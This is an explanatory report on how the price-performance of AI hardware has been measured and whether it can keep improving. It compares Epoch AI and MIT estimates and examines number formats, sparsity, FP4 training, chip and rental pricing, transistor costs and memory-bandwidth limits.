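# Will AI hardware price-performance keep improving at historical rates?

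## How the historical rate is measured

The price-performance of AI hardware is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. It has grown roughly exponentially since at least the mid-2000s. Forecasters of AI use its growth rate as an input because the computation used to train a model depends on both the developer's spending and price-performance. Published growth rates differ widely, and researchers disagree about whether the growth can last.

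According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for most of the growth so far. But spending cannot more than triple every year for long, and as it slows, price-performance will have to account for a larger share of whatever growth remains. Epoch AI has published two rates of improvement in price-performance, 30% and 49% a year, two years apart, and the difference compounds. After ten years, a dollar would buy about 14 times as much computation at the lower rate and about 54 times as much at the higher one.

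### Terms and units

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images that also suit the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google, Amazon and others design their own AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of them a chip can do per second. Price-performance usually means a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its price. The peak comes from the maker's specification sheet. Real training runs reach perhaps 20 to 70% of it, but this doesn't affect the growth rate as long as the share stays steady.

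The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. It equals ln 2 divided by ln(1 + yearly growth). Growth of 30% a year means a doubling every 2.6 years, 41% a doubling every 2.0 years, and 49% a doubling every 1.7 years. The usual comparison is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The number formats FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's operations per second but reduces precision. Some analysts therefore count bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the bits per number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second at FP16 and 2,000 trillion at FP8 does 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second in both formats. This measure doesn't fully remove the effect of shorter formats, because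 designers can give one format extra circuitry. Nvidia's B300 runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, so halving the bits still raises its bit-operations per second by about 55%.

### Choices that change the answer

In the GPU studies that Epoch AI reviewed in 2022, doubling times ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Much of the spread came from what each author counted. Bergal estimated in 2019 that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at FP32, every 3.0 years at FP16, and every 1.8 years at FP16 with "fused" instructions, which multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI suspected that the last figure was partly due to fitting a trend to only nine data points. The number format can also change which card ranks highest. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), an AMD gaming card had the best price-performance at FP32, but an Nvidia card did about ten times as many operations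 per dollar with four-bit whole numbers.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 because almost every GPU since 2006 supports it. This makes the series consistent, but it can miss the parts of a modern chip that perform most of the AI computation, especially tensor cores, which carry out an entire small matrix multiplication with one instruction.

The measured rate also depends on which chips are counted and how they are weighted. An average across a catalogue of GPU models gives a gaming card that few AI developers buy the same weight as a chip that fills data centres. Weighting by sales fixes this, but the average then also reflects changes in what people buy. If buyers move from an expensive chip to a cheaper one of equal speed, average price-performance improves even though no individual chip has improved.

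Price can also be measured in different ways. An analyst can use the purchase price or the rental price, and can count the chip alone or the chip with its share of the server. Adjusting for inflation makes little difference. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that price-performance improves by 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. The constant-dollar rate is higher because a chip whose price rises only as fast as inflation counts as no more expensive than before.

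### The estimates

For the 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates, and dropped everything from before 2006, when GPUs were not yet general-purpose computers and performance figures were hard to verify. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released from 2006 to 2021. Across all of them, FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. It doubled more slowly, every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52), for the 57 models that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in a given month.

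For 26 GPU models that machine-learning researchers had used in notable work, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI was wary of this faster figure because laboratories had probably moved up to better GPUs over the period, in which case part of the trend reflects their budgets. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years, the same figure that Ajeya Cotra had assumed in a 2020 forecast of advanced AI.

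The 2023 revision focused on chips known to have been used in machine learning. Across 33 of them, Epoch AI found that price-performance at FP32 doubled every 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6 to 2.9), against 2.5 years for GPUs in general. It used inflation-adjusted launch prices where it could. Google's TPUs had no launch price because Google only rented them out, so Epoch AI used Google Cloud's advertised rent on one day in July 2023, minus an assumed profit margin of 40%. The resulting series mixes purchase prices with adjusted rents, and an error in the assumed margin would skew the price-performance of the rented chips relative to the rest.

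A year later, Epoch AI estimated in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) that the performance per dollar of leading data-centre hardware doubles every 2.6 years. To include the server in each GPU's price, Epoch AI took the full cost of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, at the GPU's release and divided it by eight. It adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices.

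For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took all the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, across 24 chip models, and divided their total peak bit-operations per second by the amount buyers spent on them. The result rose from about 560 billion to about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, in constant 2025 dollars. A fitted exponential grows 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed that figure in November 2026.

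Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to one product line, Nvidia's H100 and H200. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, made up almost four fifths of spending, and price-performance had been roughly doubling each year.

This shape makes the 49% less certain than its interval suggests. The rise from 560 billion to 1.4 trillion over two and three-quarter years is a factor of 2.5, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series is flat at the start and high at the end. Epoch AI's quarterly table also implies a gain of only 2 or 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when the switch to Blackwell was nearly complete. The interval comes from resampling twelve quarters that contain a single large change of generation, so it can't account for uncertainty about how often such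 changes will come.

The most detailed study outside Epoch AI is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), from a group at MIT. It collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the company's first in the mid-2000s to the B300 of 2025, and fitted an exponential to each measure. It used nominal launch prices, but Nvidia often publishes none for its best chips, which it sells to corporate customers in negotiated bulk deals, so the per-dollar results leave out about a third of the GPUs. Operations per dollar grew 40.8% a year at FP16 and 31.3% at FP32. Some chips can skip zeros when the data contain enough of them in the right pattern, and counting that ability raises the rates to 49.7% and 39.6%.

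| Estimate | Chips | Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 per dollar of GPU price | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | FP32 per real dollar, some prices from rents | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak performance per real dollar of server price | 30% | 2.6 years |
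| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per real dollar of chip price | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs to 2025 | FP16 per nominal dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs to 2025 | FP32 per nominal dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |

### Why the figures differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT attribute their disagreement with Epoch AI's earlier work to two decisions. Epoch AI's dataset covered about 170 devices from many makers, while the MIT group included only the chips that dominate AI work. Epoch AI also analysed tensor cores separately from a GPU's ordinary cores, whereas the MIT group counted whichever kind was faster, reasoning that both compete for the same space on the chip.

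The MIT group and Epoch AI differ most on raw performance, before price is taken into account. At FP32, the MIT group found it growing 51% a year, against 28% in Epoch AI's data. But launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also rose, by about 15% a year, and the two sources nearly agree on growth in performance per dollar, at 31% and 30%. Using a growth rate for performance as the rate for price-performance will therefore give a large overestimate. Huang's law, the claim that the AI performance of GPUs grows much faster than Moore's law, can lead to this mistake because it leaves out price.

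The FP16 rates still differ, at 41% and 30%, partly because of the number format. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the MIT group used FP32 speeds for the older chips. The move from 32 to 16 bits therefore counts as progress in its series. Halving the bits once over eighteen years is worth roughly 4% a year. Correcting for inflation would have the opposite effect, by two or three points.

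The 49% estimate covers three years, while the others cover ten or more, and its lower bound of 36% is below the 39 to 41% that several longer series give for AI chips. It is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up, but better evidence that progress on the chips developers actually buy has not slowed.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2025 GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Dividing the unrounded figures gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years, the same rate as the sales-weighted trend.

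The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because it depends on the starting point. The P100 was the last flagship before tensor cores, so the comparison includes the whole jump in performance that they brought. Epoch AI's table also includes the A100 of 2020. Price-performance improved about 3.7 times from that chip to the GB300 five years later, or about 30% a year, and slightly more after adjusting for inflation between 2020 and 2023.

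### What goes into the price

All these rates depend on what sellers charge, and a chip's price can move for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Write it as

price = cost / (1 − margin),

where the margin is the share of the price that the seller keeps after the cost of making the product. If the margin stays constant, price and cost grow at the same rate, and the growth of price-performance is the same whichever of them one uses. A change in the margin acts once. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports, which puts its prices at about four times its costs. Competition that drove the margin down to 50% would bring prices to twice cost and so halve them. Spread over five years, this would add about 15% a year to the growth of price-performance, and afterwards it would add nothing.

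Google's and Amazon's chips do well under the same formula because Epoch AI prices them differently from Nvidia's. Both companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas for Nvidia's chips it uses what customers pay Nvidia. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and Nvidia's GB300 offers only 2.3 times. If Google sold the TPU at Nvidia's margin, its price would quadruple, its score would drop to about 1.5, and the GB300 would be the better buy. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method favours Google's and Amazon's chips. The effect on the growth rate is small while these chips' share of spending is small and steady. But if the industry moves towards chips that companies design for themselves, the measured average will rise even if no chip improves.

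Rental prices also reflect the state of the market, and there are several kinds. Spot prices move with demand, while on-demand capacity rents by the hour at a fixed price that providers seldom change. Most of the business by value goes through privately negotiated contracts of six months to five years. Advertised prices often lag behind the contract market, and it may be that nobody pays them. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, sets out these distinctions and includes an index of one-year contracts for the H100. That rent rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip, by then more than three years old, was no faster than before, so a dollar of rent bought 28% less computation than it had five months earlier.

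Rents for older chips rose because demand for running AI models grew so fast. Most observers had expected Blackwell to pull those rents down, because it computes more cheaply. New GPUs were also scarce. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. In the spot market, some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a Blackwell B200.

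A shortage of memory chips raised prices further. In early 2026 contract prices for some kinds of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which tightened the rental market further. In August, according to Stanciuc, the companies that assemble servers around Nvidia's chips told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases on systems shipping from early 2027. A 15% increase cancels about four months of progress at 49% a year, or six months at 30%. A series based on server prices, like the 2024 series, would capture the whole increase, while one based on chip prices alone would miss any part that comes from memory elsewhere in the server.

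By late November 2026, rents for some AI chips were falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) relayed the main figure in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026): rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks. It attributed the fall to a new American export-control order, which left chips stranded on the US market, and to more expensive financing and delays in building data centres. On-demand rents for the B200 fell much less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters, said that rents for the large clusters developers use for training were still rising. None of these figures is for one-year H100 contracts, so they do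 not show whether the previous winter's rise has been reversed.

A swing of 40% up and then 30 or 40% down within fourteen months, though on different chips and contracts, is as large as a year of technical progress. Over a forecast of ten or twenty years, such swings are noise. The better denominator there is the purchase price in constant dollars, with the seller's margin tracked separately so that a one-time change in it is not mistaken for a trend. Estimating how much computation a company can add next year requires the prices the company will face, either the nominal cost of complete servers delivered that year or the contract rent for the length of time it needs them. A buyer who pays 15% more for the same server in 2027 gets 13% less computation per dollar, regardless of the long-run trend.

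## Where the gains came from and which can continue

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice analyzed what made the company's chips faster. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X of 2012, which ran about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which ran 4,000 trillion ten years later. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), a lecture at the National University of Singapore, extends the comparison to Blackwell and reports a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years.

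| Factor | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell | Share of growth to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms so that the contributions of factors that multiply together add up to 100%. The lecture did not include a number for complex instructions, so the second column reuses the 2023 figure of 12.5. With that figure, the product is close to 5,000.

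The split is rough because the list leaves out growth in power draw. Dally credits manufacturing with the rise in performance per watt, but the power draw of Nvidia's fastest GPUs also grew, by 8.6% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

### Huang's law

Dally's totals are the main evidence for Huang's law. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, traces the idea to a 2018 speech in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced "a new law". Huang said GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. He overstated the Moore's law figure, since doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain in five. Huang has also declared Moore's law dead, including in 2022 when defending the prices of new gaming cards, and Dally now calls it "largely dead".

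The MIT group objects that Huang's law mixes number formats, from FP16 down to FP4, although the shorter formats can do less. It estimates that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and says formats can't keep getting shorter. The 5,000-fold figure compares the K20X at FP32 with Blackwell at FP4 with sparsity switched on. According to datasheets, a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system runs about 2,500 trillion operations per second at FP16 without sparsity, roughly 630 times the K20X's FP32 rate. Using that figure lowers annual growth from 103% to about 71%, which is still much faster than Moore's law.

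### From a chip to a dollar

Both of Dally's totals measure performance per chip. According to the MIT group's figures, launch prices of Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPUs rose 22.7% a year, or about twelvefold in twelve years. A 5,000-fold gain per chip is therefore only about 400-fold per dollar, even including the gains from short number formats and sparsity.

The second die is the clearest case. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the machines that print chips limit its size. Nvidia got round the limit by joining two of the largest possible dies and selling them as one GPU. Dally told the Singapore audience that "we kind of cheated a little bit". Two dies do twice the work but need twice the silicon. Manufacturing and the second die together multiplied performance by 6, which is less than the rise in price. By this calculation, formats, instructions and sparsity supplied the whole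 gain per dollar. The calculation is a little unfair, since the chips' much greater speed was part of the reason Nvidia could raise prices.

The step from the H100 to the GB200 was better for buyers. Nvidia's description of Blackwell Ultra lists 2 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion FLOP/s) at FP8 for the older generation and 5 for Blackwell. Each die became only about 25% faster, and the rest of the speedup came from adding a second die. Epoch AI's scores imply that a GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 at its 2025 price, which gives 1.76 times the performance per dollar. None of that gain comes from FP4, because the GB200 runs FP4 exactly twice as fast as FP8 but with half as many bits, so its bit-operations per second are the same. Nvidia could add the second die cheaply because the cost of making a chip is a small part of its price. It can add more silicon again, but each time it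 has to accept a lower margin or find savings elsewhere.

### Instructions: almost nothing left

Before a chip can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. By Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, these steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction. The arithmetic in a simple instruction, one multiplication and one addition, uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead takes twenty times as much energy.

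Tensor cores reduced the overhead per operation. Their first matrix instruction, introduced with the V100 in 2017, multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. This takes 128 operations, and the arithmetic uses 110 picojoules. The overhead is still 30 picojoules, but it is spread over 128 operations instead of two, so the total energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.

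Later instructions do even more work each, and Dally estimates the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%. Eliminating it would let a chip do roughly 12% more arithmetic for the same energy, but designers could make that gain only once. The same limit applies to specialised AI chips. A chip that uses no instructions would have had an enormous advantage over the GPUs of 2012, but it has very little over today's.

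### Sparsity: a gain that depends on the model

Many of the weights in a neural network (the numbers it learns in training) are close to zero, and the network works about as well if they are set to zero. Dally spent four or five years looking for hardware that could take advantage of this. This was difficult because the zeros fall in irregular places, while fast hardware needs a regular flow of numbers.

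2:4 sparsity forces a model's zero weights into a regular pattern. The developer sets at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, then trains the model a little further so that the remaining weights make up for those removed. The chip stores the other two weights and their positions, uses the positions to select the matching inputs, and multiplies only those, which halves the number of multiplications.

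Developers get the doubling on the datasheet only if they have pruned and retrained a model in this way. Zeros in other places don't help. Because the method starts from trained weights, it does little to speed up the training run that produced them. Sparsity also adds less peak speed on Blackwell Ultra, the version in the GB300, than on Nvidia's original Blackwell. It raises peak FP4 speed from 10 to 20 petaFLOP/s on the original, but from 15 to 20 on the Ultra, a gain of a third. Dally's 2023 slides list sparser patterns, and sparsity in the data as well as the weights, as future directions. A pattern that kept one weight in four could double the speed again, but the model would have to remain accurate after losing three quarters of its weights.

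### Shorter numbers

Number formats were the largest factor in both accounts because shorter numbers take much less work to multiply. In long multiplication, every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, so two 32-bit numbers need 1,024 small products and two 8-bit numbers need 64. Dally's energy figures fit this closely, with a 32-bit integer multiplication taking 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one taking 0.2. The energy for addition grows only in proportion to the number of bits, from 0.03 picojoules at 8 bits to 0.1 at 32.

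A multiplier's size shrinks with the square of the number of bits, so three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, could make it up to 64 times smaller. Dally puts the gain at 32-fold, which fits the original Blackwell, where the last halving, from 8 bits to 4, only doubled the speed. Other parts of the chip don't scale with the square of the bits. Tensor cores still add up their results at FP32, for example, and the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length.

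**How four bits can be enough.** A four-bit number has only sixteen codes. In Nvidia's FP4, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a format that divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.3, dividing by a scale factor of 0.05 turns it into 6, the largest value FP4 can represent. Another number in the block, 0.11, becomes 2.2, which the chip rounds to 2 and reads back as 0.10. If the block also contained a 3, the scale factor would have to be 0.5, and the 0.11 would round to zero. Small blocks limit how many numbers lose precision because of one large number.

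Each group of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number in total. Dally says a well-chosen scale that cuts off the most extreme values makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

**Training in FP4.** Running a finished model in four bits is easier than training one in four bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a 2026 report on two of Nvidia's open models, includes one comparison in which the 16-bit and 4-bit versions both scored 52.2% on a software repair test. The 4-bit version scored 2.4 points lower on a test of command-line work and 1.9 points higher on a test of office tasks.

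Training is harder because rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens (word fragments). Nvidia's 2025 recipe keeps about 15% of the layers in a higher-precision format. It also rounds gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) up or down at random so that the errors average out. Nvidia used the recipe to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained at FP8. It did worse on coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%.

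*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) compared several recipes on two medium-sized models and combined the best parts of each. In the largest published test, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion parameters in NVFP4. The usual metric is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the longer format |
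|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average |

The gap seems to shrink as models grow, though the last row rests on a different method. Nvidia switched copies of the 550-billion-parameter model to 16 bits at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model entirely at 16 bits. In a more direct comparison in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the gap also fell, from under 1% on a small model to under 0.6% on a larger one. A slightly higher loss may also matter little in use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that when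 Nvidia switched a related model to 8 bits late in training, the loss improved but scores on tasks didn't.

None of these models is four-bit throughout. Agrusa and colleagues tried quantising every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The exempt layers reduce the gain. If FP4 runs four times as fast as a 16-bit format, as on the GB200, and 15% of the matrix work stays at 16 bits, the whole runs

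1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8

times as fast. FP8 throughout would give 2, so the move from FP8 to FP4 is worth about 1.4 times instead of 2.

Some scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a model's loss, take into account numerical precision as well as model size and training data. Those published in 2025 favoured about four bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) put the most cost-effective precision between 4 and 8 bits, *QuEST* (2025) found 4 close to optimal, and *Quartet* (2025) concluded that FP4, a four-bit format, might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3. *Quartet* treats rounding as equivalent to having a somewhat smaller model and somewhat less data, which a developer can offset by adding more of both.

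Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, dispute this. They argue that part of the error remains however long training lasts, because weights can keep flipping back and forth across a rounding boundary. They fitted their scaling law to 375 results from models of 280 to 910 million parameters, trained on up to 35.8 billion tokens, and it predicted held-out losses better than the earlier laws. The law implies that the best precision rises with the training budget. If so, the largest developers would be the first to stop gaining from lower-precision formats.

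A theoretical analysis from the same month, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), finds that in a simplified model of training, low precision need not limit the accuracy that training can reach. Nvidia's evidence so far also doesn't fit Kim and colleagues' prediction well, since the gap is smallest on a model 600 times the size of Kim and colleagues' largest. But that model kept its most sensitive layers at higher precision, a choice that also follows from their law. FP4 looks secure for most of a large training run, but not for all of it.

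There is less room for gains below four bits. Dally says that future formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits", but concedes that the step after FP4 will be harder than the early ones. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Scale factors also take up relatively more space as the numbers shrink. If they add half a bit per number, that is an eighth of a four-bit number and a quarter of a two-bit one. Researchers have trained models of up to 3.9 billion parameters with ternary weights, which take only the values −1, 0 and 1. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that models at two bits or fewer need more training tokens. Processing those tokens takes more computation, which offsets some of the saving.

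### How much of the GB300's lead is FP4

Epoch AI scores the GB300 at 2.33 and the GB200 at 1.76, relative to an H100. The two chips have the same number of transistors and use the same manufacturing process, and Nvidia's specifications list the same FP8 and FP16 speeds for the GB300 as for the GB200. The GB300 is 50% faster at dense FP4, at 15 petaFLOP/s instead of 10. Nvidia made room for this by cutting the speed of other formats, including INT8 and FP64, by more than a factor of ten.

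The GB300's score comes from FP4, the format in which it does the most bit-operations per second. Scored at FP8 it would get

2.33 / 1.5 ≈ 1.55,

which is 12% below the GB200. The entire lead rests on FP4. For a buyer who computes at FP8, the GB300 costs about 13% more for the same arithmetic, though it also has 50% more memory and computes part of the attention step twice as fast.

This also affects the industry average, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Scoring the chip at FP8 instead of FP4 would cut the growth between the first and last points of Epoch AI's series from about 40% a year to about 31%. Much of the apparent acceleration since 2023 therefore depends on whether buyers use FP4.

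Those who do use FP4 gain less than the peak figures suggest. In a standard benchmark, 512 GB300 chips using NVFP4 trained a 405-billion-parameter model 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200 chips using FP8, according to Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*. The GB300's peak speed in NVFP4 is 3 times the GB200's in FP8. Some of the 1.9-fold speedup would also have been possible on the GB200, which runs FP4 too.

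### Transistors

For decades, most of the improvement in chips came from smaller transistors, helped by Dennard scaling. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if a transistor's voltage falls along with its size, its power falls in proportion to its area. Engineers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without making the chip hotter. Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, when voltages could not fall much further without current leaking through transistors that were switched off. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia article on Dally's 2023 talk, says engineers now have to find a new idea for every generation because this scaling ended.

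Shrinking chip features has contributed much less than the names of process nodes suggest. Dally measured a threefold gain in performance per watt from "28 nanometres" to "4 nanometres", although the names imply a sevenfold gain, and notes that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than threefold.

The cost per transistor has also stopped falling, according to Milind Shah of Google. He calculated the cost of 100 million transistors on each node since 28 nm, which went into mass production in 2012, and found that it had stayed flat. Before then, it had fallen by about 30% with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports his finding and notes that Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a chip-design company, had reached the same conclusion in 2014. Expensive equipment is much of the reason. A single tool for printing the finest patterns costs about $200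 million, and a leading-edge factory costs $20 to $30 billion.

A short calculation shows when a denser node raises costs. Chipmakers print chips on round wafers of silicon. If the price of a wafer rises by a fraction p, the number of transistors per unit of area rises by a fraction d, and the share of working chips stays the same, then

new cost per transistor / old cost per transistor = (1 + p) / (1 + d).

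The cost per transistor rises whenever wafer prices increase by a larger percentage than density. Press reports put wafers on TSMC's N2 node about 50% above those on N3, so N2 would need 50% more transistors per wafer to keep the cost per transistor the same. TSMC's next planned density gains are much smaller. It plans A14 for 2028, with over 20% more density than N2, and A13 for 2029, with 6% less area. If A14 wafers cost 50% more than N2 wafers, each transistor would cost up to 25% more. For A13, a wafer price increase of just over 6% would cancel the savings from the smaller area.

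Current roadmaps include further shrinking. Intel plans its own 14A node, and IMEC, a Belgian research centre that works with the major chipmakers, has published a roadmap that runs well into the 2030s and relies on stacking transistors. But a 20% increase in density over about three years is only about 6% a year, compared with 41% a year when density doubles every two years.

Wafer prices overstate the rise in manufacturing cost if part of the increase is profit. A foundry that raises its gross margin from 50% to 60% charges 25% more for a wafer that costs the same to make. Estimates of manufacturing cost also conflict. Shah's slide describes the cost per transistor as flat, while Tom's Hardware describes the same data as showing an increase since 2012. The cost per transistor also depends on the age of the node, because the share of chips that work rises as a factory gains experience.

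Price-performance can improve even if the cost per transistor stays flat. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 at about 1.4 times the price, so buyers got about 1.8 times as many transistors per dollar from a nearly unchanged process. New nodes also save energy, which cost per transistor doesn't measure. But manufacturing's threefold gain over twelve years is only about 10% a year. Even if buyers received all of that gain at no extra cost, price-performance growth of 30% a year would need another 19% a year from design, number formats or thinner margins, and growth of 49% would need another 36%.

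## Limits set by memory, energy and physics

Most of the growth rates cited so far measure peak arithmetic speed. A chip reaches that speed only if memory and other chips supply data fast enough and its owner can power and cool it. Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic, and physics sets a minimum on the energy ordinary chips use.

### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, so the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to run the whole model again for every token. Dally pointed out in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that a chip serving one user reads every weight and uses it in only one multiplication. Arithmetic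 speed usually limits prefill and training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, limits decode.

Large models don't fit in the memory on the processor itself. Their weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A rule known as the roofline model gives the fastest speed a program can reach:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

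When Nvidia's B300 runs Llama 3 70B for one user, memory bandwidth limits the chip to about 0.4% of its peak computing speed. The chip can do 4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second, but its memory delivers only 8 trillion bytes per second. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, each of which takes one byte when stored at FP8. With one user, each byte read is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip can do at most 16 trillion operations per second. Generating a token requires reading all 70 billion bytes, which takes 8.75 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 114 tokens per second.

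Batching helps because the chip can read a weight once and use it for many users.

| Users in the batch | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion/s) | Tokens/s, all users | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 114 | 114 |
| 32 | 64 | 512 | 3,700 | 114 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 4,500 | 32,100 | 63 |

Up to about 281 users, each extra user costs nothing. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit and everyone's text slows down.

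This calculation leaves out the KV cache, in which the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. Users can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache. For Llama 3 70B at one byte per value, the cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes about 1.3 gigabytes. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and about 160 users with conversations of that length. The chip would then have to read 285 gigabytes at each step and could produce about 4,500 tokens per second in total, 14% of what its arithmetic speed allows. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls this a "memory capacity wall", which the roofline model doesn't capture because it includes bandwidth but not capacity. AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, make the problem worse because their conversations grow very long.

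### The gap between arithmetic and memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, FP16 speed grew 62% a year and memory bandwidth about 23%. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The P100 of 2016 could do about 29 FP16 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and the B300 can do about 281. A program therefore has to reuse each byte roughly ten times as much on the B300 as on the P100 to run the chip at full speed.

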